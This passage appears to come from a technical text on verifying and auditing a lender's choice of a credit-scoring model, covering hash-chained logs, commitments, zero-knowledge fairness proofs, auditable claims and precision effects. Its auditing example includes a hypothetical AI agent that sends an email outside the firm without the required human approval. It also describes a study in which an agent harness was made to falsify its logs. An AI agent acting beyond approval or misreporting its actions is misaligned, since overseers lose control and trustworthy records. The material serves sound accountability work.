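The lender could still publish several commitments, such as one for a tolerance of 0.010 and another for 0.015, and then open whichever selects the model it prefers. Pre-registration in a public register reveals this, provided the register lists every plan the lender has filed and the choice each plan governs. For station plans, Teusch and Keszöcze recommend that a city publish its contract, with a version number and an outside timestamp, before it receives any proposals. If a lender did the same, competitors could read its thresholds. It can register a commitment instead of the text, as long as it must open the commitment by a fixed date.

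### Chained logs and outside dates

The log of training runs grows every day, so a single hash at the end would leave the earlier entries unprotected for weeks. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

h(n) = SHA-256(entry n, h(n − 1))

If an analyst changes the approval ratio of run 32 from 0.77 to 0.79, that run's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored with run 33. But an analyst who controls the whole log can recalculate the 16 hashes from run 32 to run 47 in well under a second. The analyst can also delete the last few runs, and the shorter chain will still be consistent.

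The lender can close both gaps by depositing the latest hash with someone it does not control, such as a timestamping service or its regulator. The log itself stays private. If the lender makes a deposit every night, it can still rewrite that day's entries before the deposit, but changing earlier entries would contradict a hash that someone else holds. The deposits protect only what the lender wrote down, so an unaltered log may still be incomplete.

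An outside timestamp shows that the contract existed by a certain date, but it does not rule out an earlier search. The lender could train its models secretly in August, write a rule that selects its favourite, seal the rule on 1 September and then repeat the search to create the log. Testing on applications that arrive after 1 September would guard against this, at least for the approval ratio. Alternatively, an outside party could hold the final test data and release them only after receiving the sealed choice.

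The lender also has to tie the name "M3" to one file. If analysts retrained the model in November and saved it under the same name, the September contract would seem to cover the new version. The contract should therefore include the hash of the model file and of the code that prepares its inputs, and the production system should log the hash of whatever it loads, with the date. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) remark in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it is not uncommon for people to suspect organisations of running a different program from the one they claim to run.

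### An audit trail with approvals in it

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) combines several of these tools in one design. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version the customer used, what its settings were, and who had approved it. In many organisations that information is scattered across training software, configuration files and emails.

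The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of software attached to existing tools report technical events, such as the start of a training run, an evaluation, a deployment or a change of settings. People enter three further kinds of event:

- An approval authorises something, such as using a dataset or deploying a model.
- A risk waiver allows a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or purpose.
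- An attestation states that something is true, for instance that an evaluation is complete.

Each of these entries names the person responsible and gives the reason, the models or data it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents. If the lender wanted to start using M3 before its compliance team had finished a check, a waiver would record who allowed this, why and until when.

The storage layer records technical and human events in one hash-chained log. Organisations that need more protection can have each writer sign their entries, or deposit hashes with an outside service. When several companies share responsibility for a system, one can give another a signed reference to an entry and a few facts about it without handing over the whole log.

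Auditors work through the third layer. They can recalculate the chain to look for alterations, then filter the log by model, dataset or deployment to get a timeline. An auditor of the lender could check that the approval of M3 came before its deployment on 1 October, and see whether anyone had changed the cut-off since. The software can also log the auditor's access, and it could enforce some rules, such as requiring an approval before any deployment.

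Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that the design is practical. A developer can attach it to a common training tool with a few lines of code, and managers can enter approvals without editing that code. They have not yet studied how auditors use such a trail or whether it changes anyone's behaviour. They also warn that the trail shows the order of events but not their causes, and that an employer could misuse it to monitor staff. An approval has no dedicated field for rejected models, so the lender would need to attach its full selection contract and log the contract's hash.

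### Proofs about a hidden model

An auditor can inspect a model file and check its hash, but the lender may be unwilling to show the file to applicants or the public. In their work on accountable algorithms, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and co-authors addressed this problem by arguing for procedural regularity, which means that an authority decides every case by the same rule and fixes the rule before it knows whose cases it will decide. The authority can commit to the rule without publishing it. A selection contract applies the same idea one step earlier, to the rule for choosing the model.

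*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) describes Kroll's protocol, in which the authority adds an entry for each person to a public log that nobody can overwrite. The entry contains commitments and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else about that information. For the lender, the statement would be that the decision follows from the applicant's data and the model the lender committed to. A sealed record also has to protect an honest lender, and later analysis found a flaw in the original protocol that let any applicant falsely accuse the authority of misconduct.

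Many such proofs spot-check the arithmetic. The prover commits to the model and to intermediate results, and the verifier tests them at random points that the prover could not have predicted. A false result has only a negligible chance of passing.

The same method can prove a statement about fairness. The obvious way is to prove every prediction on a test set and then compare the two groups. That is slow for large models, and the result holds only for that test set. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, instead calculate an upper limit on the gap between the groups from the model's weights and some summary statistics about applicants. For a logistic regression the limit is

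gap ≤ 0.25 × |Σ wᵢdᵢ| + 0.5 × Σ |wᵢ|sᵢ

where wᵢ is the model's weight on input i, dᵢ is the difference between the two groups' averages on that input, and sᵢ is the furthest that anyone's value lies from their own group's average. Suppose a model has two inputs with weights of 2 and −1. The group averages differ by 0.10 on the first and 0.05 on the second, and nobody is more than 0.5 from their group's average on either. The first term is 0.0375 and the second is 0.75, so the limit is about 79 percentage points, even if the true gap is only a few points.

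The limits are even looser in practice. On the Adult income data, three logistic regressions with gaps of 0.192, 0.074 and 0.048 had limits of 10.32, 8.87 and 1.17, although no gap can exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the limit as a score for comparing models of the same design. This comparison can still be crude. Between two neural networks, the gap fell from 0.095 to 0.007, but the score only from 57.0 to 54.8. The formula also uses the model's average output, whereas the lender's approval ratio depends on how many applicants fall on each side of its cut-off. An applicant could not tell from a proven score whether M3 meets the floor of 0.80.

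The method is fast, however. On one laptop core, a proof took about 3 milliseconds for a logistic regression and 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. The larger proof was 1,175 megabytes and took 16 seconds to check. Proving every prediction would take an estimated 17 years for a network of nearly that size. For the Adult logistic regression it took only 5.4 seconds, so a lender with a model that small could feasibly prove its actual gap on a named test set.

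A lender that knows the test set beforehand can tune its model to that set. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by following much the same order as a sealed contract. The auditor fixes the measure and the acceptable range, the developer commits to the model, and the auditor then chooses the test data. The developer then proves the model's score on that data. The measure can be a fairness gap, such as the difference in the model's loss between two groups. Proving the benchmarked operations took 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters.

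None of this proves how the lender made the model. A proof of training shows that a hidden model came from running a stated procedure on a committed dataset, which rules out a hand-made model or records added from elsewhere. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents such a proof for XGBoost, which trains boosted trees like M3. The method checks the finished trees without repeating the training. It runs every record through them and checks that each question was the best available split and that each end point has the right value.

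The proof for 100 trees trained on data from about 30,000 credit card clients took 22 minutes over a fast local network and 38 minutes over a slower connection. The two computers exchanged 61 gigabytes. At that rate, proving the training of all 46 models in the lender's pool would take about 17 hours on the fast network and require exchanging about 2.8 terabytes. Only the party that takes part in the exchange can verify the proof, so the lender would have to repeat it for each new auditor.

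Training proofs for neural networks take much more computation. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needed about 15 minutes for every training step of a moderately sized image model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only adapting an existing language model by training a small part of it. Its proof fails if someone swaps a record, skips an update or changes a setting. Allen and colleagues judge that verifiable training is still far from practical for the most advanced models. All these certificates hold only under their assumptions. For example, *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the provider has not forged the committed dataset.

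### Changing a sealed contract

Teusch and Keszöcze propose a new, numbered version of the contract and a new review whenever an input changes, so that a lender doesn't have to keep using a rule it no longer believes in. The old version stays unchanged, and the new one includes the old version's hash, so nobody can replace the old version unnoticed.

Suppose that in March 2027 the board decides it would give up $15,000 of profit per 1,000 applicants for more equal access, instead of $10,000. At the lender's own exchange rate, the tolerance rises to 0.015 and the rule selects M4. The board already has the table of finalists, so it knows this when it votes. The second version should record:

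- what changed, who changed it and why
- which results the board had already seen
- which model the old rule selects and which the new one selects, here M3 and M4

The board may change the tolerance, but it cannot present the new one as set before it saw the results. For the new tolerance to count as set in advance, the board has to seal the second version of the contract, run a new search and measure the winning model on new data.

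If an analyst finds in mid-September that the test data put 300 applicants in the wrong group, the lender should recalculate the approval ratio of every model, including those it has dropped. Correcting only the finalists' ratios could change which model wins. The old figures stay in the log, with a new entry that explains the error.

Sometimes the lender cannot wait for a new contract, for instance if M3 suddenly starts refusing nearly everyone. It can switch to another model under a waiver that names the person responsible and expires in, say, 30 days, and complete a new contract before the waiver expires. The lender may also have to delete an applicant's personal data, which would break the chain of hashes if the data were part of it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller records kept elsewhere. The lender can then delete the fuller record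 without breaking the chain, but nobody will be able to repeat the original test exactly.

### Choosing among the tools

Most lenders should start with hashes and timestamps from an outside party, which are inexpensive and would expose most later changes. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the expense mainly when the person checking is not allowed to see the model, so a regulator who can demand the model file does not need one.

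| Tool | What it establishes | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two copies of a file are identical | When the lender made the file | Almost nothing |
| Commitment | The lender fixed a hidden file and later opened the same one | Whether it made other commitments that it never opened | Almost nothing, but the lender must not lose the random number |
| Hash-chained log | Nobody has edited one entry and left the rest alone | Whether someone rebuilt the chain or cut off its end | Some software, and staff time for entering approvals |
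| Outside timestamp or checkpoint | The file or log existed by a certain time | Whether the lender had already seen results | An outside service and regular deposits |
| Pre-registration | The lender filed this plan before the stated search | Whether it ran a secret search first | Less freedom to adapt, and some disclosure to competitors |
| Dated model versions | Which file the contract covers and which file the production system logged | Whether the production log is accurate | Storage for each version |
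| Zero-knowledge fairness proof | A hidden model has a stated score | Whether the score reflects the fairness people care about | From 3 milliseconds to 343 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' tests |
| Proof of training | A hidden model came from a stated procedure and a committed dataset | Whether the data were sound and what other models the lender trained | 22 to 38 minutes and 61 gigabytes for one credit model in Melissaris and colleagues' tests |

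## Auditing a past choice from its record

Suppose that in September 2027 a regulator sends an auditor to examine the lender's choice of M3. The lender states on its website that it chose the model "for equal access, under a rule we fixed before seeing any results". The auditor has the selection contract, the log of 47 runs, the model files and the hashes that the lender deposited with a timestamping service. She takes seven steps:

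1. Restate the lender's statement as claims that evidence could settle.
2. Verify the seals and dates. Recalculate each hash, compare it with the outside deposits, and list every version of the rule.
3. Compare the run log with records that someone else keeps, such as computing bills.
4. Recompute AUC, approval ratio and profit from the model files and the test data.
5. Reapply the thresholds and the selection rule to the recomputed figures.
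6. Vary each threshold in turn to see which one decided the outcome.
7. Confirm that the model in service is the one the lender selected.

The order of these checks matters because reapplying the rule establishes little if the results are wrong or the lender left some out. The lender's internal auditors could do most of the checks before any regulator asks. The Federal Reserve's nonbinding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) makes internal audit responsible for checking whether a bank follows its own policies on models.

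### Turning the statement into claims

Zhao and co-authors (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapt a rule from accountancy. Before accepting certain engagements, an accountant has to ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. Zhao and co-authors call a claim auditable if it specifies four things in advance:

- the policy, including its version
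- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test before an auditor checks any records. For a claim that passes, and is a claim that every action of some kind met a policy, the auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish at least one genuine violation. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action of that kind, and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

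The worked example is an invented firm whose AI agent emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Its policy requires a person to approve a permission naming the recipient and the attachment before each email is sent. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway keep separate logs.

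| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
| For one email, all three logs agree, and the server recorded the approval first | This email complied, but the claim needs the same for all the others |
| The gateway delivered an email to a press address. The agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no permission for it | Contradicted |
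| The firm lost the server's log for the hour in which the agent sent another email | Undecidable for this email |
| The agent's signed log is intact and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the same account |

One bad email contradicts the claim, but good emails support it only if the auditor knows she has seen every email.

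The lender's statement turns into four claims.

| Claim | Records, and who writes them |
|---|---|
| A. The rule in the contract, applied to the models in the log, selects M3 | Contract, log and model files (the lender) |
| B. The rule that the lender applied on 23 September 2026 is the one it sealed on 1 September | Versions of the rule (the lender); deposited hashes (the timestamping service) |
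| C. The log lists every model that the lender tested in between | Log (the lender); bills (its cloud provider) |
| D. M3 has scored every online application for an unsecured personal loan since 1 October 2026 | Production log (the lender); count of credit reports bought (the credit bureau) |

None of these claims mentions equal access, because records cannot settle whether the approval ratio is a good measure of it.

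### What signatures cannot show

The lender could sign every entry in its log, chain the entries together and deposit the hashes each night. Zhao and co-authors prove that these measures can't justify a verdict of "supported" on claim C. The proof assumes that outsiders' records are accurate and beyond the lender's control, and that the lender may leave things out of its own records.

The log, the signatures and the deposited hashes for September 2026 would be the same whether the analysts made 47 runs and logged them all or made a 48th and never logged it. That unlogged run could have produced a model with an AUC of 0.784 and an approval ratio of 0.88, which would have beaten M3 under the lender's rule. An auditor who relies on these records alone must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases. "Undecidable" is the only verdict that is not wrong in either case, because "supported" would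 be wrong if the 48th run took place and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not.

The proof doesn't allow for a verdict that is only probably right. An auditor could still find it unlikely that anyone hid a run, for instance because several analysts who dislike each other shared the log. She should report this as a judgement about the people, not a finding about the signatures.

Experiments on real software support the same conclusion. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and write their logs. They made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs, omitting the model's reply in half and inventing a sentence in the other half. The harness's own hash chain verified all 28 logs. They also kept a second log, outside the harness, of the messages between harness and model. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs exposed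 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. Careful reading was much less effective. The best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations in another set of logs, and a panel of people noticed 37%.

A log can be incomplete without anyone being dishonest. In 19 of 28 unmodified runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out tool calls the model had made, because it doesn't save replies it rejects. A lender's training script could similarly leave out unfinished runs if it wrote to the log only when a run finished.

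### From an agent's emails to a lender's models

Auditing the choice of a model differs from auditing an agent, partly because every email in the example has to pass through the firm's gateway, while an analyst can train a model on a laptop without going through one. The nearest equivalent to a gateway would be an outside party that holds the test data, scores models on request and counts how many it has scored.

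The lender's rule is also less secure than the firm's email policy. The firm had its policy before the agent sent anything, but the lender could rewrite its rule after seeing the results. The auditor therefore has to investigate the rule's history, which is the purpose of claim B.

Zhao and co-authors assume that the audited party never logs an action it didn't take. That is reasonable for an agent's emails, but a lender could gain by logging a model that doesn't exist. Because the tolerance is measured from the best AUC in the pool, a fictitious M1 would be enough to exclude M4. So the auditor needs M1's file and has to test the model herself.

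In one respect, the lender's choice is easier to audit than a person's past approval of an email, which can't be repeated. Anyone with the files can repeat the lender's tests and apply its rule again.

### Comparing the log with the bills

*AS 1105* is a standard on audit evidence from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. It distinguishes occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that the record includes everything it should. To test occurrence, the auditor takes each run in the lender's log and looks for it in the cloud provider's job list. To test completeness, she takes each job in the list and looks for it in the log.

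If the provider has kept only monthly totals, she can still compare those. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this method, called compute accounting, for data centres. The operator adds up the computing it has declared and shows that too little capacity is left for a forbidden training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests building such totals from verified receipts for each job.

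Suppose the run times in the lender's log add up to 16 hours and the provider billed 23. The other seven hours are enough for 21 more runs of 20 minutes each. Someone may also have used them to prepare data or forgotten to switch off machines. Declared and actual use can also differ because some training methods repeat calculations to save memory. The auditor can ask about the gap, but it does not contradict claim C.

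Matching totals would not support the claim either, because a lender's boosted trees need so little computing that someone could do dozens of extra runs on a laptop without their appearing on any bill. Compute accounting is better suited to models that take thousands of chips to train.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose a better record for future searches. Monitoring software registers every run, including failed and interrupted ones, with an outside service when the run ends, and the service holds the signing key. A later reader can then see how many runs there were and how many the researchers kept. But they acknowledge that the record omits runs made outside the monitoring software.

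### Why recomputed figures can differ

Many logs would not contain the figures an auditor needs to check. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 projects that used software libraries for privacy, fairness and similar aims. Only 118 of 5,733 calls to those libraries concerned fairness, and developers did not usually log fairness measures. An auditor may therefore find an AUC for every run but no approval ratios, and have to calculate the ratios from the model files.

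She should do this even if the log is complete. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) notes that training logs show that reported numbers came from real runs, but do not rule out tampering with the data or a model that looks up the answers from case identifiers.

Her figures may differ from the lender's even if nobody has done anything wrong. Borrowers who had missed payments in 2026 may have repaid since, which changes the AUC. The lender may have deleted some applicants' data at their request, or updated its method of inferring which group people belong to. A new version of the software may treat missing incomes differently. Even with identical data and code, a different chip may round numbers differently.

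*Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, November 2026) reports measurements of this last effect. Zhang and Chu kept the trained models, records, cut-offs and audit code the same, and varied only how the computer did the arithmetic. They tested logistic regression, a small neural network, boosted trees and two language models that answered yes or no about each record, using four public datasets on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions. They used 64-bit arithmetic as the reference, except for the larger language model, where they used strict 32-bit arithmetic.

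Strict 32-bit arithmetic changed none of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions on any of three processors. TF32, a common faster setting that rounds some inputs to about three significant digits, changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, with only about 22 decisions changing on both. Such arithmetic settings changed no verdict in the main tests. When Zhang and Chu weighted the survey data to represent the population, one gap moved from 0.04999 to just over the limit of 0.05.

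The study also tested reduced-precision setups that companies use to save money, which can change the stored weights and the software as well as the arithmetic. With FP8, which stores numbers in eight bits, 3,654 of the smaller model's decisions, or 1.8%, changed. On the employment data, the larger model went from failing to passing a test of equal selection rates for men and women.

| Larger model, 20,000 employment records | Strict 32-bit | FP8 |
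|---|---|---|
| Share of people selected | 44.7% | 54.4% |
| Gap between men and women (limit 0.05) | 0.0567 | 0.0417 |
| Gap if both setups select the same number of people | 0.0567 | 0.0541 |
| Gap with survey weights | 0.0550 | 0.0478 |

FP8 passed at the original cut-off, but it also selected many more people. When both setups selected the same number, both failed. Zhang and Chu conclude that the audit result depends on the setup, not that FP8 is fairer. Across the study, every verdict that changed at the planned cut-offs was already uncertain, because the limit lay within the gap's 95% interval. No setup changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule, which resembles the lender's floor of 0.80.

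These results suggest that rounding poses little risk to the lender. Boosted trees like M3 never changed a decision when only the arithmetic changed. M2's approval ratio would fall below 0.80 on the lender's test set only if 25 approvals in the less favoured group became refusals. TF32 changed at most 0.065% of the decisions on any dataset, which would be six or seven among 10,000 applicants. Retraining a model is riskier than rescoring the saved file. A new random seed changed 6 of the neural network's 60 verdicts.

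Zhang and Chu propose a stability check. Before scoring anything, the auditor declares the groups, weights, tests and admissible setups, which include the one in service and a strict control. She confirms the settings, scores the saved model at least twice under each setup, and reports the range of every measure. A verdict is robust if every run produces it. Otherwise, she either audits the exact setup in service or narrows the set of admissible setups, and reports which she did. She also reports separately whether a different sample of people might have changed the verdict. The auditor has to choose the setups because a company could choose one under which it passes.

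### When a ranking moves and the models do not

The lender's rule depends on comparisons between models, and these can change even if every prediction stays the same. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, studied systems that find relationships between the people, places and things named in a document. They saved the systems' predictions and changed how they scored them, for instance with a corrected answer key or a different cut-off. They compared systems by the difference between their accuracy on relationships within a sentence and on relationships across sentences.

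The order reversed in 13 of 57 checks on 21 pairs of systems. Ten of the reversals came from the same change, between a fixed cut-off of 0.5 and each system's own cut-off, so they are not ten independent findings. The other three came from a new answer key. In one of these, a system went from leading by 0.031 to trailing by 0.005, a gap too small to show which system is better. Lu, Zhu and Li mostly used retrained copies because the released versions they ran scored well below the published results.

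The lender compared all its models at a cut-off of 16.7% risk. Their approval ratios might rank differently if the cut-offs were set so that each model approved the same share of applicants.

Lu, Zhu and Li also give a simple condition under which a reversal is impossible. Let d be the difference between two models' scores under the first way of scoring, and let a and b be how far each model's score moves under the second. The order cannot reverse if

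|d| > a + b

M3's AUC is 0.005 higher than M4's. If updated repayment data changed each AUC by 0.002, M3 would still be ahead. If the data changed each by 0.003, M4 would move ahead only if its AUC rose and M3's fell. A smaller change would bring M4 into the feasible set. It misses the limit by 0.001, so it would qualify if its AUC rose by that much relative to M1's and M1 remained the best model.

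One proposal for rankings in general is to declare the permitted ways of scoring in advance, average over them, and call two models tied if the interval around their difference includes zero. On rankings of translation systems from 2019, these ties covered all 14 reversals, but the method was too cautious. For 66% of the ties in one language pair and 88% in another, at least one way of scoring could separate the two systems. The ties also covered only 73% of reversals on later translation data and 3 of the 13 in the main study. The lender's auditor would do better to list each way of scoring with the model it selects, because an average could hide the one setting that matters.

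### Which threshold decided

With the measures confirmed, the auditor reapplies the rule and then moves one threshold at a time.

| What she varies | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC tolerance below 0.003 | No model qualifies |
| From 0.003 to just under 0.006 | M2 |
| From 0.006 to just under 0.011 | M3 |
| From 0.011 to just under 0.018 | M4 |
| 0.018 or more | M5 |
| Approval floor up to 0.86, with the tolerance at 0.010 | M3 |
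| Approval floor above 0.86, with the tolerance at 0.010 | No model qualifies |

The lender's tolerance of 0.010 is near the top of the range that selects M3, so an auditor with limited time should concentrate on how the lender chose that value. She would have to rescore all the models to vary the 16.7% cut-off as well.

### The model in service

The auditor can compare the hash of M3's file in the contract with the one in the production log, but the lender writes both. If she has the model file, she can also run test applications through it and the live system and compare the scores. In Zhang and Chu's tests, the scores of boosted trees always differed by less than 0.000001 between processors, so a larger difference would suggest another model or different inputs.

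Auditing is harder without the file. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines services that sell access to AI coding agents and might secretly substitute a cheaper model. Existing tests compare a service with the claimed model in one standard setup, although an honest provider may change the instructions or switch off a reasoning mode. In the paper's measurements, this method wrongly flagged honest providers of one model in 68.6% of audits. Comparing the service with all nine permitted setups reduced the rate to 1.4%. More evidence made the single-setup test worse, because it became better at detecting harmless differences.

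*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) proposes listing the permitted setups in the claim and accepting the claim only if one of them explains all the evidence. The lender's contract could likewise list the software versions under which M3 may run. When the evidence is inconclusive, the paper's protocol returns "cannot attribute" instead of a guess.

A live test covers only the day it is run. For the rest of the year, the auditor can rescore the stored applications and compare the results with the lender's decisions. The credit bureau's count of reports sold shows whether any applications are missing.

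### The lender's audit

The lender's audit supports claim A, because the recomputed figures match the log to three decimal places, M1 exists, and the rule selects M3. It also supports claim D, because the lender received 40,000 applications, the bureau sold it 40,000 reports for them, and M3's file reproduces every decision. The audit cannot decide claim C, because nobody can account for the seven extra hours of computing.

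The problem is claim B. The lender kept its rule in a file with a version history, and its nightly deposits covered both that file and the log.

| Date in 2026 | Entry | Covered by an outside deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | First version of the rule, with a tolerance of 0.015 | That night |
| 17 September | Test results for M1 and M4 both in the log | That night |
| 20 September | Rule unchanged | That night |
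| 21 September | Second version, with a tolerance of 0.010; last test result | That night |
| 23 September | Choice of M3; contract states that the board fixed the rule on 1 September | That night |

Someone cut the tolerance two days before the choice. Under the original tolerance, a model needed an AUC of at least 0.777, so M4 would have qualified and won with its approval ratio of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for M3. M3's estimated profit is $5,000 higher per 1,000 applicants, or about $200,000 higher over 40,000 applicants. If 40% of those applicants belong to the less favoured group, and both models approve 60% of the others, M4 would have approved 384 more people from that group than M3.

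The evidence contradicts claim B, provided the timestamping service is reliable. It proves that the lender did not apply the rule it sealed on 1 September, that changing the rule decided the outcome, and that the results for M1 and M4 were in the log at least three days before the change. It does not establish whether the last test result came in before or after the change, because both happened between the same two deposits and only the lender's own clock recorded their order.

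The history doesn't prove that anyone changed the tolerance to exclude M4, or that whoever changed it had looked at the results. Two innocent explanations would also fit. The board may have voted for 0.010 on 1 September and a clerk may have typed 0.015, in which case the first file was wrong and the contract records the vote correctly. Or the board may have kept its limit of $10,000 per 1,000 applicants and corrected its estimate of what AUC was worth. That limit gives a tolerance of 0.015 if each 0.001 of AUC is worth $667, and 0.010 if it is worth $1,000. The history also doesn't show that M4 was the better choice, which remains a value judgement.

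Under PCAOB's standard, an auditor who finds that two pieces of evidence conflict has to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict, and asking the company's staff is not enough by itself. So she should ask for documents that would tell the explanations apart:

- The board's minutes from 1 to 21 September. A vote for 0.010 on the first day would point to a typing error, and a later vote would show that the board changed its rule during the search.
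- The account that made the edit, any note attached to it, and the name of whoever authorised it.
- The access log for the test results, to see whether that person had opened M4's.
- The tests that valued 0.001 of AUC at $1,000, with their date and the reason someone commissioned them.
- The first message in which the head of branch lending argued for M4. If she sent it before 21 September, the lender tightened the tolerance after someone had proposed the model that the change excluded.

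She should also ask the chief credit officer about the contract's "Objection" field, where the recorded reason for keeping to the limit is that the board had set it before anyone saw the results. If the officer knew about the edit, the officer approved a false entry. If not, someone let the officer overrule a colleague for a reason that may not have been true.

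## What an accurate record still leaves unknown about values

Suppose the auditor resolves all her open questions in the lender's favour. She finds that the board did vote for a tolerance of 0.010 on 1 September and a clerk mistyped it, and that the seven unexplained hours of computing went on preparing data, so the log omits no runs. She now knows exactly how the lender chose M3, but not how much the lender values equal access or whether its applicants' access has become more equal.

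### One choice fits many weights

Give each finalist a single score:

score = profit + λ × approval ratio

Profit is measured in thousands of dollars per 1,000 applicants and the approval ratio in points (hundredths), so λ is how much profit, in those units, the lender would give up to gain one point. Each finalist ranks above the one listed before it in the table once λ exceeds the profit given up per point gained by choosing it instead.

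| Model | Score | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 118 + 74λ | below 0.43 |
| M2 | 115 + 81λ | 0.43 to 0.60 |
| M3 | 112 + 86λ | 0.60 to 1.25 |
| M4 | 107 + 90λ | 1.25 to 2.00 |
| M5 | 101 + 93λ | above 2.00 |

Each finalist is best for some λ, so the lender could have installed any of them and found a weight afterwards to justify it. The auditor can infer from the choice of M3 only that λ lies between 0.60 and 1.25. If the lender had chosen M1, the auditor could not even have ruled out a λ of zero.

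This range also assumes that the lender traded profit for points at a fixed rate, but its board capped the total cost at about $10,000. A board that valued each point at $5,000 but would not exceed the cap would also have chosen M3.

### Models that no weight selects

A model is undominated if no other model is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. All five finalists are undominated on profit and approval ratio. Hutter (2019) points out in *Fairness without Regret* that any option that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is undominated, but an undominated option need not maximise any weighted sum. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives convexity as a condition under which every undominated option is selected by some weighting. Convexity here means, roughly, that for any blend of two options' results, some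 available option does at least as well on every criterion.

A short list of models never meets that condition, because nothing lies between one model and the next. Each of the lender's finalists still has its own range of λ, but only because each further point of approval ratio reduces earnings by more than the last. If M3 earned $113,000 instead of $112,000, M1 would be best for λ below 0.42 and M3 from there up to 1.50. M2 would never be best, although it would still earn more than M3 and have a higher approval ratio than M1. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such an option unsupported.

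Hutter gives the example of a university choosing among applicants by IQ and grades. Amy has an IQ of 100 and a grade of 10, Isa has an IQ of 110 and a grade of 9, and Zac has an IQ of 140 and a grade of 8. Isa beats Amy on IQ and Zac on grades, but every weighting of the two measures puts at least one of them ahead of her.

If the lender had picked M2 when M3 earned $113,000, the auditor could have rejected any claim that it applied one exchange rate throughout. She could not have called the choice irrational, because the value of a point may fall as the ratio rises. A lender that valued each point at $1,000 up to a ratio of 0.80 and at $300 beyond it would choose M2. In *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, Kinney (2025) uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that people who care about both accuracy and fairness should add up weighted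 utilities. Each utility may rise steeply at first and then level off, so the argument allows for a lender like this one. The theorem does not determine the weights, which people must settle by moral argument.

When the right weights are uncertain, Hutter proposes agreeing on a range of reasonable weights, finding the best option for each, and choosing the fairest of those options. M2, M3 and M4 are each best for some λ from 0.5 to 1.5, so if the board had declared that whole range reasonable in August, the method would have selected M4 as the fairest of the three. Without that declaration, the same range could be used as an excuse for choosing any of them.

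### What a total hides about its parts

Another way to see the problem comes from Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, who study what happens when someone judges one part of a system by the success of the whole. Suppose an answer to a maths problem succeeds only if it is correct and in the required format, and a program scores the format. An auditor measures how well the program's scores separate successes from failures. If q is the share of failures that had the right format anyway, the program's AUC is

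A = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A_own measures how well the program ranks successes above badly formatted answers, which is the task it is meant for. A_cross measures how well it ranks successes above answers that were well formatted but failed for another reason. Even a perfect format checker can do no better than chance on that second comparison.

If A is 0.80 and q is 0.5, A_own could be anything from 0.60 to 1. Once q is at least as large as both A and 1 − A, A_own could be anything from 0 to 1, so knowing A does not narrow it down. This happened in a test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As a language model learned to format its answers, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96 and the format program's AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.506, close to guessing, although its A_own was still 0.995. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing a component on its own failures.

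The choice of M3 is like a total because it depends on the weights of several criteria at once. To learn one of those weights, the auditor needs a choice that would have come out differently if that weight had been different.

### Several choices by the same lender

Further selections can provide such choices. If the lender gives up $3,600 next year to gain four points, λ must be at least 0.90, and the range narrows to 0.90 to 1.25. If it instead refuses to give up $1,000 for four points, λ must be at most 0.25, and no single λ fits both years.

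Economists have a more general test, which doesn't assume a fixed exchange rate. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed a preference for the first. She contradicts herself if, at other prices, she buys the second when the first would have cost less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea from Paul Samuelson's axiom of 1938 through Hendrik Houthakker, who extended it to chains of choices in 1950, to Hal Varian's practical tests of 1982. The modern axiom covers chains too. If basket x_t is revealed preferred to basket x_s, directly or through other choices, then

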